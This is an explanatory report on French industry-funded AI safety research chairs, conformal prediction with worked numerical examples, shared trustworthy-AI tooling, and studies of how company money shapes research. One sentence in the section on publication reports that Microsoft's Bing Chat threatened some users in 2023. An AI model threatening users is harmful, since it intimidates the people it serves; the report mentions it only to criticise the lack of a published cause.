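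Five UTC laboratories take part in the chair. Heudiasyc and the mathematics laboratory LMAC develop methods. Fondation UTC pour l'innovation (2022) describes the other three as sources of applications: Roberval in mechanics and manufacturing, BMBI in biomechanics and health, and Avenues in urban engineering.

UTC planned for six doctorates, one research engineer for three years and more than ten internships. At three years per doctorate, the doctorates and the engineer add up to 21 years of work. If the €890,000 paid for all 21, it would provide about €42,000 a year for each person, with nothing left for travel, equipment or interns. The plan probably depends on other funding too, and UTC says that all the partners provide staff.

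One doctorate attached to the Safe AI chair had a different funder, ANR, from the start. UTC's *Explanation Methods for Uncertainty Estimates* advertised a three-year project, starting in October 2023, on explaining why a model is uncertain. The student would join a team supported by the chair and a junior professorship. The number of doctorates around a chair is therefore a poor measure of what its sponsor funded.

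Destercke's list of students on the Heudiasyc website has six doctorates in progress. These are not necessarily the six that UTC planned, since one of them, on 3D satellite images, involves the French space agency. The chair is listed there as funder only for a postdoctoral researcher, Louenas Bounia, who started in 2024. It is also listed as funder in a separate thesis proposal on event detection, the subject of Bruce Cyusa Mukama's doctorate. The chair may well have paid for others too.

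By autumn 2026 the chair was close to the end of its five years. Neither Destercke's project list nor UTC's page on the chair mentions a second term. Destercke is also part of a project on risk management and safe industry that runs until 2030 within the Sorbonne's AI cluster. Its partners include Renault, the insurer AXA and the car parts maker OPmobility, but he doesn't list Sopra Steria among them.

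### Three research areas

The chair's best-documented area is prediction with a guaranteed error rate. UTC wants these guarantees for complicated outputs, such as images and measurements over time, as well as for yes-or-no answers. Possible uses include predicting factory faults, recognising obstacles in front of a vehicle and forecasting energy use.

The team also works on robust models. It studies what UTC calls "small and bad" data, as opposed to big data, and models that have to work in conditions that differ from those they were trained in. For example, a drone controller may work perfectly in simulation but fail in real wind. A fault detector may also encounter a kind of fault that was unknown when it was trained. It should then flag the fault as new instead of assigning it to a familiar category.

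The remaining area is collaborative learning, in which models get help from one another or from a person. A system that detects falls at home might combine a microphone with a floor sensor, and it should keep working if one of them breaks. Human help is expensive, so the model has to use it sparingly. If a plant has 10,000 unlabelled images and its expert has time to label 200, the model can select the 200 whose labels would probably improve it most.

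The student projects on Destercke's list cover all three areas. They include a doctorate on collaborative learning with uncertain data, a master's project on classifiers that withstand a change in the data, and a doctorate on monitoring the manufacture of hydrogen tanks.

### Conformal prediction with 99 examples

Conformal prediction, the main method in Mukama's doctorate, turns a single answer into a set or range of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. For example, if a power company uses a model to forecast the next day's electricity demand and accepts an error rate of 10%, the method gives a range with a 90% chance of containing the actual demand.

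1. An engineer takes 99 days that the model did not see in training. For each day she records the gap between the forecast and the real demand. This gap is the score.
2. She sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the threshold. Say it is 40 megawatt-hours.
3. If the model forecasts 1,000 megawatt-hours for tomorrow, she reports a range of 960 to 1,040.

The position of the threshold comes from a short formula, in which *n* is the number of calibration examples and α is the accepted error rate:

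- position = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up
- here, (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90

The extra 1 counts tomorrow's gap, which brings the total to 100 with the 99 old gaps. If tomorrow is the same kind of day as the others, its gap is equally likely to take any place in the order from smallest to largest. In 90 of the 100 places it is no bigger than the threshold, so the range contains the real demand with a probability of 90% (leaving ties aside). The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds for a bad model too.

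The same reasoning applies to categories. *Conformal prediction*, a conference tutorial proposal by Destercke, Messoudi and Cyusa Mukama (2025), gives the example of a classifier that mistakes an Alaskan Malamute for a Siberian Husky. Conformal prediction would make the classifier answer with both breeds, which is vaguer but more trustworthy. Engineers can add the procedure to most existing models without retraining them.

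The method needs at least nine examples for an error rate of 10%. With eight, the formula gives the ninth smallest score, which does not exist. Even with 99, the result depends partly on luck, because the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. For the set she has, the long-run rate will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%, or within about one if she has 999 examples.

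The condition that tomorrow must be the same kind of day is much harder to meet than it looks from these numbers. Statisticians call it exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new examples should make no difference. A change of season breaks it, and so does an algorithm that chooses which cases to examine, because those cases are no longer a random sample. ONERA advertised a doctorate starting in October 2026, *Prédiction conforme pour l'estimation d'évènements rares par apprentissage actif*, that combines conformal prediction with this kind of selection to estimate rare events.

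### Boxes around pedestrians

Mukama's research extends the method to object detection. A detector in a car draws a rectangle around each pedestrian by predicting four numbers at once, one for each side. The team wants margins wide enough that all four sides of the true rectangle fall within them 90% of the time.

The simplest solution divides the 10% error equally among the four sides, so each may be wrong 2.5% of the time. This is safe but makes the margins wider than necessary. If the four errors always grew and shrank together, a 10% limit on each side would be enough. Another solution uses the largest of the four errors in each example to set one margin for every side. When one side is much harder to place than the others, this makes the other margins too wide.

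*Copula-based conformal prediction for object detection* (Cyusa Mukama, Messoudi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a copula, a mathematical description of how several quantities vary together. This allows a different margin for each side while still controlling the joint error. The paper tests the method on two public collections of driving images: KITTI, which comes from a single vehicle platform in Germany, and the larger BDD100K, which comes from several in the United States. The table gives the average volume of the regions at 90% confidence for the best version of the method, where a smaller volume means a more precise prediction.

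| Method | KITTI | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the error for each side | 442,000 | 1,620,000 |
| One margin for all sides | 48,600 | 984,000 |
| Copula | 34,800 | 888,000 |

Compared with a single margin, the method reduces the volume by 10% on BDD100K, but the volume is the product of four widths, so each margin is only about 2.5% narrower on average. On KITTI the margins shrink by about 8%, but the results vary so much that the spreads of the two methods overlap. The improvement over the equal-share method is clearer.

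The guarantee also applies only to objects that the detector finds. During calibration, the team pairs each predicted rectangle with a real one and ignores the pedestrians that the detector missed. Suppose 100 people cross the road and the detector sees 80. The method guarantees good rectangles for about 72 of the 80 and provides no guarantee for the other 20. A missed pedestrian is the more dangerous error, and the thesis proposal had aimed to control both missed obstacles and false alarms. The 2024 method also does not yet cover the label, which identifies the object as a person or a car.

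A year later the team reported a more basic problem. Copula methods lose their guarantee on limited data if the estimated copula is wrong (Cyusa Mukama, Messoudi and colleagues, 2025, *Hierarchical Copula-based Conformal Prediction and Exact Validity via Nested Prediction Regions*). The team added a second calibration step, which removed the error in its experiments when the data set was large enough and the computation precise enough. This correction would be useful to an engineer who had adopted the first version.

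### When 90% means 54%

A 90% guarantee can hide a large group of cases for which the system is nearly useless. Suppose a factory inspects 1,000 parts.

| | Parts | Right answer in the set | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common parts | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Rare parts | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All parts | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The system meets its target exactly, but a customer who buys only the rare part gets a system that fails almost half the time despite being certified at 90%.

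An engineer can fix this by calibrating the rare part separately, with its own 99 examples and threshold. She would have to go through about 990 parts to find them. But the rate within the rare group is also an average, and it may hide a bad supplier or poor lighting. Ten types of part, five suppliers and four lighting conditions make 200 groups, which need 19,800 examples in total.

UTC's aim of a guarantee "for each individual, rather than on average" is the extreme case of this, where every part is its own group and no group has 99 examples. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can achieve this with answers precise enough to be useful. Barber and colleagues set out these limits in a 2020 paper that *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) cites. Researchers therefore look for approximations, or for ways to measure how unequal the guarantee is.

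Other companies also pay for work on this problem. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) comes from the Markets and Learning chair, whose sponsors are Air Liquide, BNP Paribas Asset Management, the power company EDF, the telecoms operator Orange and the railway company SNCF. The European Union and the French state also supported the paper. The five companies are in very different businesses, but any of them could have rare cases that an average conceals.

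Cyprien Gilet, another researcher at Compiègne, is working on a related question. In 2022, the UTC foundation used company money to fund his postdoctoral research on controlling classification errors. He now has a permanent post at UTC and is continuing this line of research with public money, leading a €250,000 ANR project on minimax classifiers until 2029. These models are designed to minimize the worst error rate instead of the average. In the factory above, such a model would give up some accuracy on common parts to do better on rare ones.

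### Problems, data and products at Compiègne

According to *Robust event detection for complex data*, Heudiasyc's proposal for the thesis that the chair financed, Renault runs a joint laboratory with Heudiasyc that gives the team driving data, expertise and the chance to run experiments. Another UTC chair, on health monitoring, would supply data for detecting falls in retirement homes. The proposal says Sopra Steria had a part in the earlier research but does not list it as providing data or a test site for this thesis.

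That is understandable, since Sopra Steria does not make cars. Jean-Bernard Rampini, its director of corporate ventures and a foundation board member, said the company wanted to keep its staff at the forefront and offer new solutions to large organisations.

Turning a method into a product is the least certain part of the plan. The foundation expected the research engineer to take case studies at least as far as a prototype, and it counted a future start-up or engineering centre as a sign of success. SAFE AI Chair's *Research assistant* describes the same work for the recruit, using case studies from laboratories, companies or public bodies in fields from health to agronomy. The recruit also had to approach new partners, supervise student projects and help organise visits and events. That is a lot of work for one person on a three-year contract, who seems unlikely to bring more than one or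 two prototypes to a standard that a factory would accept.

The thesis proposal suggests two other routes. Renault, which was already interested in the methods, might put them in its cars. Or the team's algorithms might become part of a free software library such as MAPIE, from the French start-up Quantmetry, or Amazon's Fortuna. One of MAPIE's lead developers, Blot, wrote his doctorate with both Quantmetry and a public laboratory, so the same people sometimes build these tools and do the research.

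Commercial suppliers have also adopted the general method, conformal prediction. MathWorks' *Quantify Uncertainty in Object Detection Using Split Conformal Prediction* shows engineers how to apply it to an object detector in the company's 2026 software. The method is older than the Compiègne chair, so the chair can't claim credit for it. A manufacturer can now use the basic version without sponsoring a chair, which leaves chairs to work on the harder cases.

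### Company engineers in the Toulouse team

Companies supply engineers for Claire Pagetti's work at Toulouse. Before the current CertifEmbAI chair, she led the CertifAI chair with four co-chairs from public research. ANITI lists two Airbus engineers, Adrien Gauffriau and Mélanie Ducoffe, and one from the IT company CS Group as senior collaborating researchers.

The team worked on running neural networks safely on new kinds of processor, and on proving that a whole system behaves safely when one of its parts has learned from data. Gauffriau co-wrote a 2021 paper on certifying a compact version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An Airbus engineer knows what evidence a certification authority will ask for, while an academic without that experience could easily spend three years proving the wrong property.

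The team's methods reach products through aviation standards, which the team helps to write. ANITI lists a 2021 statement of concerns by the joint European and American working group, EUROCAE WG-114/SAE G-34, among the chair's publications. If the standard allows a method, Airbus and its competitors can use it to support applications for certification. A method the standard does not allow has little commercial value in aviation, even if its mathematics is good.

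The research also interests suppliers. Iban Guinebert, a doctoral student on the CertifAI chair, defended his thesis in December 2024 on building neural networks into a chip with safety assurance. According to ONERA's *Méthodologie pour l'intégration d'IP de réseaux de neurones dans une puce* (2024), an engineer from the chipmaker NXP was an invited member of the jury.

The ANITI cluster paid for François Bachoc's chair on uncertainty, one of 18 it chose from 51 proposals, while ONERA, Airbus, Liebherr and Vitesco supplied what ANITI calls realistic problems and data. Bachoc notes that both doctoral students belonged to ONERA as well as the university's mathematics institute. A company can therefore influence a chair's research without funding it.

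### ALTEN, Crédit Agricole and the Bordeaux sponsors

The chair at CentraleSupélec divides the work most explicitly. Wassila Ouerdane, a computer scientist, leads the research, and ALTEN promises to turn the results into "operational solutions" for its clients. The two had already worked together for about five years on teaching and joint doctorates. The chair is funded for three years from March 2026, with its scientific launch planned for that autumn, so it is too early to judge its results.

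ALTEN supplies the use cases. In one, agents on the factory floor adjust production while others manage orders and deliveries. In another, an electricity grid follows fixed rules at peak demand and optimises freely the rest of the time. Others come from city traffic and from defence, where a swarm of drones must respect its rules of engagement.

Small errors add up when agents work in groups. If ten agents work in a chain and each is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, the whole chain is right only about 90% of the time. Similarly, ten clear accounts of what each agent did may not explain why a factory stopped. The chair wants to combine these accounts into one that an auditor can check. It also plans to build business rules and physical laws into the agents, so that some dangerous decisions become impossible rather than unlikely.

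CentraleSupélec expects to use real industrial data. But ALTEN is an engineering consultancy, so much of the relevant data probably belongs to its clients. That may be one reason it wants manufacturers, energy companies and transport operators to join the chair later. Until they do, the use cases could remain descriptions without real data.

Crédit Agricole is better placed because it can test a method in its own bank. Its DataLab, an in-house data science team, supports the chair that Sonia Vanier leads at École Polytechnique. According to the school, her team will combine machine learning with older techniques based on explicit rules, and build in the reasoning of the bank's operational staff. The researchers also want to detect and correct biases in training data and reduce AI's energy use.

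Banks have a calibration problem that factories mostly avoid. An inspector can cut open a casting to check for cracks, but a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it calibrates a model on past borrowers, the guarantee may not hold for the kinds of applicants it used to refuse. Loan officers may know which refusals were doubtful, so their knowledge is worth including, but they may also pass on the prejudices that the chair wants to remove.

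According to LaBRI, the Bordeaux academics defined the subject before they met sponsors. The five companies that joined include a consumer credit bank, a network of estate agents and an industrial AI firm. Companies this varied are unlikely to supply one common data set, and the launch announcements mention none.

The Bordeaux chair puts more effort than the others into talking to the public. In October 2025 it held an afternoon event on the EU's AI Act, with legal explanations and accounts of practical experience, and its holder, Laurent Simon, gives interviews to popular science magazines. A clear explanation of the law may be more useful than a new algorithm to an estate agency with no AI laboratory.

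| Chair | Problems | Data and test sites | Research staff | Who makes a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiègne | UTC laboratories, Sopra Steria, other partners | Renault joint laboratory, health chair, public driving images | five UTC laboratories | open; possibly Renault, software libraries or a start-up |
| Toulouse (Pagetti) | aviation certification | not stated | ONERA, universities, CNRS, Airbus, CS Group | aircraft makers, if standards allow |
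| CentraleSupélec | ALTEN's use cases | industrial data, owners not named | CentraleSupélec | ALTEN |
| Polytechnique | Crédit Agricole and the researchers | not stated; the DataLab gives support | Polytechnique, with industrial experts | not stated; probably the bank |
| Bordeaux | academics, before sponsors joined | not stated | LaBRI, including two doctorates | not stated |

### Doctoral students on a company's payroll

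Many doctoral students in France do their doctorates as company employees under the Cifre scheme, while a public laboratory supervises their research. Université Paris-Saclay tells applicants to one of its doctoral schools that many companies take students into their laboratories or R&D departments this way.

When a gift funds a chair, the company pays the foundation and the laboratory takes on the student. The sponsor may see the chair's work only once or twice a year. A Cifre student has a manager at the company who can change priorities from week to week, but the student also gets much closer to the real system.

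LaBRI's *Students* lists one student who works with SNCF on recognising defects in rails and another who works with the transport operator Keolis on how weather affects trams and buses. An outside team would struggle to get SNCF's images or find someone who can say which defects matter.

Maxime Fuccellaro's thesis, from 2021 to 2024, is the closest to safe AI. He worked with the company Mangrov.ai on how to detect and correct drift in a running model. A model drifts when its predictions get worse as the world changes. Simon, who holds the Bordeaux chair, was one of his supervisors. Mangrov.ai was not among the chair's first sponsors, so a company could get three years of work on a central problem of the chair, with the same academic, without sponsoring the chair.

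A Cifre contract suits a company that has a specific problem and wants to keep the person who solves it. It suits a broad question less well, because the student has one employer and normally three years. The agreement between the company and the laboratory also sets what the student may publish, so a student who finds that the employer's defect detector is unreliable is in a more awkward position than one paid by the university.

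### Confiance.ai and shared tools

Companies that need the same tools can also build them together. ActuIA reported that France launched Confiance.ai, a research programme on AI for critical systems, in January 2021 with €45 million over four years. Its yearly budget of more than €11 million is over 60 times that of the Compiègne chair.

IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai* lists 13 founding members: nine industrial companies, including Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and Sopra Steria, and four research organisations. SystemX, a technological research institute near Paris, coordinated the work at the state's request. By the first autumn, the partners expected a network of more than 40 organisations to work together at sites in Paris-Saclay and Toulouse (CEA-List, 2021).

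The consortium started from what its members needed to put AI into a vehicle, a ship or a power station and then looked for methods, whereas a chair usually starts from one academic's field and looks for uses. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* presents the main result as a guidebook for engineers, covering the steps from a system's design to its use in a product, with a catalogue of software. The members released this in March 2024 as a "digital common good".

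According to CEA-List, the programme had published 120 documents and offered more than 60 software components by the time it ended in September 2024. The partners had developed 30 of the components and evaluated the rest. Evaluation is also valuable, since a manufacturer with ten ways to measure uncertainty mainly wants to know which one works. But these figures measure output, and the number of factories or aircraft using the components would be a better test.

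Companies can still sell software and services alongside the free tools. ActuIA reports that Airbus Protect, an Airbus subsidiary, offers tools for complying with regulations, and that Sopra Steria helps companies put responsible AI into production. The programme also planned a start-up to sell software for managing AI components. Sopra Steria can let everyone have the methods because it earns its money from installing them. For the same reason, it gives up less by supporting a gift-funded chair, whose results it cannot own, than a company that sells patented software would.

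Software needs maintenance after a research programme ends. The members first announced a foundation for this, and the European Trustworthy AI Association now maintains the tools. IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* invites companies, laboratories, regulators and certification bodies to join. A chair that ends after five years has no equivalent arrangement unless someone adds its algorithms to a library that others maintain.

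In June 2026 SystemX launched a successor, a 48-month project called Trust in AI Systems (CSIA). IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) lists six industrial partners, again including Safran, Thales and Sopra Steria, and three academic partners. They will test their methods on about ten cases, including a system that proposes routes for ships and another that helps air traffic controllers plan landings and departures.

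A third case, a chatbot that answers questions about past flights, is much harder to calibrate than a fault detector, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and a fluent answer may contain a wrong number. In its thesis proposal from around 2023, the Compiègne team called reliable measures of uncertainty for language "difficult and still far away" and chose to work on images and signals instead. CSIA's partners have until 2030 to try to develop such measures for air traffic data.

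## What studies show about company money and research

Company money can affect which questions researchers ask, what they find, what they publish or disclose, and whose careers advance. Arguments about sponsorship often fail to separate these effects. Suppose the maker of a crack detector sponsors a chair. The team might study cracks but ignore the operators who stop checking parts. It might test the detector only in good light, or leave a bad result unpublished. Or it might do everything properly and still grow faster than a rival team without a sponsor. Outsiders can catch a flattering test by repeating it, but they can't tell from a published paper which questions nobody asked.

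The evidence is strongest for drug trials and much more limited for AI. None of the studies below examined industrial chairs, so each finding needs checking before it is applied to the chairs in Compiègne or Toulouse.

### Which questions researchers ask

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared safety research at companies and universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these papers as work on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight topics, with help from a language model. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit only for its share of the author list.

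The companies increasingly focused on work done before a product's release, mainly alignment and testing, and left research on ethics and bias largely to the universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words linked to risky uses and failures, such as "clinician", "disinformation" and "hallucination". About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The table shows five of their eight word groups, with percentages calculated from their totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

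| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The overall gap between 4% and 6% is small, and universities neglect these subjects too. But in the last row, companies gave invented facts and coding errors twice as large a share of their papers as universities did. A customer who gets a wrong answer may cancel a subscription, while most of the harm from misinformation falls on people who never paid for the product. The pattern is consistent with companies studying the failures that cost them money, although the numbers in each row are too small to prove it.

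Strauss and colleagues grouped papers by where the authors worked, so a Stanford paper that Google paid for counts as a university paper. Their results are therefore about company employees rather than academics with company funding, such as chair holders. They attribute the gap to commercial incentives and to a school of thought that prioritizes catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but their counts cannot separate the effects of the two.

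Access to data may matter as much as a funder's motives. Only the companies that run chatbots can see how millions of people use them, so academics who want to study AI systems in use often lack the data. An industrial chair could give them better access, because its sponsor often uses AI in its own factory or bank, cares about what happens after installation, and may share its records.

An earlier count found a similar pattern. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted by topic 80 safety papers that three AI companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on the safety of several AI systems acting together, or on systems that are safe by design, for example because a formal proof covers their behaviour. They did not expect the companies' incentives to do such work to grow much.

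Yet ALTEN sponsors a chair on groups of agents, and Airbus supports one that tries to prove neural networks safe. A chatbot company can release its product without such a proof, but Airbus needs evidence a certification authority will accept. Companies that sponsor chairs therefore also pay for what they need, but the neglected subjects differ because they depend on what the sponsor sells.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues (2025) studied who funded 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They took the funders from Scopus, a publication database that extracts them mainly from the acknowledgements. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as a company, so the companies are not all Big Tech, despite the title. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9%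 in 2022. These are minimum figures, since authors sometimes forget to name a funder.

In the study, company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average across funding types. But publicly funded papers and papers with no funder favoured their own group even more strongly. This is hard to reconcile with the "greater insularity" in the study's full title.

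Company-funded papers do cite more recent work, but the difference is tiny. The work they cited was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for publicly funded papers and 5.03 for those without funding, which are gaps of about seven weeks and three months. Company-funded papers also spread their citations over slightly fewer subjects, with 77% going to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% and 72% for the other groups. Differences this small would be hard to see in the output of a single chair.

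Other pressures can narrow a research programme. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them in universities, and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies with human participants produce valuable evidence, though those with a technical background tended to value such studies less. The main obstacles they named were lack of time, money and access to participants.

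A laboratory of mathematicians might leave plant operators out of its research even without a sponsor's encouragement. To show that the sponsor was responsible, researchers would have to compare the chair with a similar laboratory that has no company money. A sponsor could even widen the programme by letting researchers into its control room, which would solve the problem of finding participants.

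### What the results say

Medicine has by far the best evidence that sponsored research favours the sponsor. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

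The reviewers used risk ratios, which divide the rate among sponsored studies by the rate among other studies. If 60 of 100 independent trials favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means about 76 of 100 sponsored trials do.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | moderate |
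| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | very low |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | not stated |

The figure for harms is too imprecise to be of much use, since its interval runs from well below 1 to almost 3. The last row suggests that some of the bias enters after the experiment, when researchers describe what they found.

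Cochrane found no gap between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks for bias, and sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means hiding from patients or doctors who gets which treatment. Sloppy methods therefore do not explain the difference, and the reviewers concluded that the bias comes from something the usual checklists do not cover. The choice of comparison is an obvious candidate, because a well-run trial can still compare a new drug with a weak alternative.

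*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of 303 trials funded only by companies (92%) favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 85 of 106 trials that also had other funders (80%). This difference does not show that matched chairs, where a public agency pays half, would reduce bias. Companies may pay alone for the trials they expect to succeed and share the cost of the doubtful ones, which would produce the same gap without any bias.

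Some reviews find no effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical research, lists 11 earlier studies. Five found an association with sponsorship and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of bacteria and related additives in infant formula, found no significant link between funder and conclusion.

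In the infant formula review, 32 of the 40 company-sponsored trials (80%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with seven of the 11 trials with a declared non-company funder (64%). The ratio is 1.26, almost exactly what Cochrane found for effectiveness. With only 11 trials in the second group, chance could easily produce such a gap, so the review doesn't confirm an effect of company funding and is only weak evidence against one.

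*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) is the best account of how industry influence can bias research on AI products. It presents arguments and cases, mostly about social media, but no new measurements. One case concerns p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

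Meta's researchers used a looser significance threshold of 0.1 when they looked for benefits to users' well-being. Joint studies of possible harm to the 2020 American election used stricter rules. In one of them, votes for Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but a correction for the number of outcomes tested raised it to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. It would have counted as an effect under the threshold used for well-being. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so the concern is the looser threshold in the well-being research.

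A study's results can also depend on when measurement starts. One study of Twitter, now X, examined whether fact-checking notes by users slow the spread of misleading posts. It measured sharing only after a note had appeared, and the notes seemed to work well. But most sharing happens before a note appears, so the effect on total sharing was much smaller.

How much of this applies to a chair depends on the kind of results it produces. A drug trial compares the sponsor's product with a rival, and a favourable result helps to sell it. A theorem in conformal prediction doesn't compare products, and any competent reader can check the proof, so a sponsor could only influence which theorem the team tries to prove.

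Tests of a working system are much more like drug trials. Take again the detector that misses 1% of cracks in daylight and 8% in low light. The team has to decide how many dark images to include:

- with 10% dark images, the miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%
- with 50% dark images, it is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.5%

Both figures are genuine and correctly calculated. A sponsor that supplies the images can make this choice for the team, perhaps without meaning to, because a factory photographs its parts under its own good lighting.

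The choice of data also affects results in ordinary academic work. The copula method from Compiègne showed a much larger gain on one collection of driving images than on the other, and the team published both results. If it had used only the collection with the larger gain, the method would have looked much better, without any error in the paper.

Much of the work chairs do falls between proving theorems and testing products, and evidence from medicine about this kind of work is also thin. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that researchers know less about how company money affects basic science than about how it affects clinical trials, and calls what they do know "not reassuring".

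### What researchers publish and disclose

Company scientists usually need their employer's approval to publish, and most have signed confidentiality agreements. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite four Meta employees who gave the US Congress internal documents and accused the company of hiding research on risks to children who use its virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

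A company can deprive other researchers of useful evidence simply by not reporting a failure. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticizes the company for never publishing a report on the cause.

Leaks and scandals cannot show how often companies withhold research. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in the number of public papers from Google DeepMind between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a press report that the company was holding research back to protect its lead. But the number of papers from three of the six universities in the study also fell noticeably, so gaps in the database may explain part of the drop.

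Other researchers need a paper's code to check its results, and the numbers on how often code is shared are better. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a conference on language technology. Public code accompanied 94% of the 50 papers by academics alone and 75% of the 44 papers with at least one company author. The sample is small and covers a single year, but the gap is large and makes sense, because a company may want to sell what the code does.

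Academics are not especially open about their ties to companies. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) covers 10,772 papers from three major conferences between 2015 and 2019. In 15% to 20% of the papers that listed only academic employers, the authors thanked a company in the acknowledgements. Only three of the 10,772 papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

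That number overstates the problem, because thanking a company is already a form of disclosure and the conferences apparently required nothing more. Ties that appear nowhere in a paper are a larger problem. Casper and colleagues give the example of a 2024 article on AI policy by 17 authors, five of whom had company positions that the article did not mention. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

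A chair's researchers work for a university or a public research body, so a company's internal approval process doesn't bind them. But their agreement with the sponsor can restrict them in a similar way if it defines test results as confidential. Chairs have an advantage on disclosure because universities announce them with the sponsor's name in the headline. Still, a reader of a particular paper may not be able to tell whether the sponsor's money paid for it.

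Selective publication could mislead readers even about a method with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a team calibrates conformal prediction for 90% coverage on ten separate sets of 99 examples and reports only the best result. The reported coverage will usually be about 94%. The guarantee still holds, so a customer who calibrates the system on new examples should expect 90%.

The Compiègne team published the flaw in its own copula method, which is encouraging, but outsiders cannot know how many flaws a laboratory has found but not disclosed.

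### Whose careers advance

Academics with company money tend to do well on the usual measures of success. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 Norwegian study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that professors with industry funding published more. The funding also let them take up newer and more interesting topics.

In AI, papers with company funding attract more citations. The table gives the figures from Gnewuch and Ruas for 2018 to 2022.

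| Source of funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None found | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Gnewuch and Ruas's headline figure exaggerates the difference. They report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, a calculation that inflates the result for small groups. (A group has an h-index of 50 if 50 of its papers have at least 50 citations each.)

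For example, 100 papers with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 citations have an h-index of 50, or 50% of the group. Keeping only every tenth paper, with 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 citations, leaves ten papers with an h-index of 10, or 100% of the group, although the typical paper is hardly any better. The medians in the table are a fairer comparison, and they still show company-funded papers with about twice as many citations as publicly funded ones.

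Funding type explains very little of the variation in citations between individual papers. The reported correlation between the two is 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation, but the usual measure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

The Norwegian result could arise solely because companies choose researchers who are already productive. Suppose half of a group of 100 professors publish four papers a year and the other half publish two. If companies sponsor 30 of the more prolific professors and 10 of the others, the sponsored professors will average 3.5 papers a year and the rest about 2.7, even if the money has no effect on how much anyone publishes.

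- sponsored professors: (30 × 4 + 10 × 2) ÷ 40 = 3.5 papers a year
- unsponsored professors: (20 × 4 + 40 × 2) ÷ 60 = 2.7 papers a year

The sponsored group publishes about 30% more, although the funding has not led anyone to write more papers. There is good reason to think companies choose academics who already publish more. Hagendorff and Meding summarise earlier research in which senior academics with more publications and more government grants were also more likely to work with companies.

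The chair at Compiègne fits this pattern because its holder, Destercke, had already worked with Sopra Steria. Comparing him with the average French computer scientist would therefore be a poor way to measure the chair's effect on his work. Comparing his own output before and after 2022 would be better, but it could still mislead, because a chair pays for doctoral students and engineers. A holder with six extra students will probably put his name to more papers, whether or not each person in the team gets more done.

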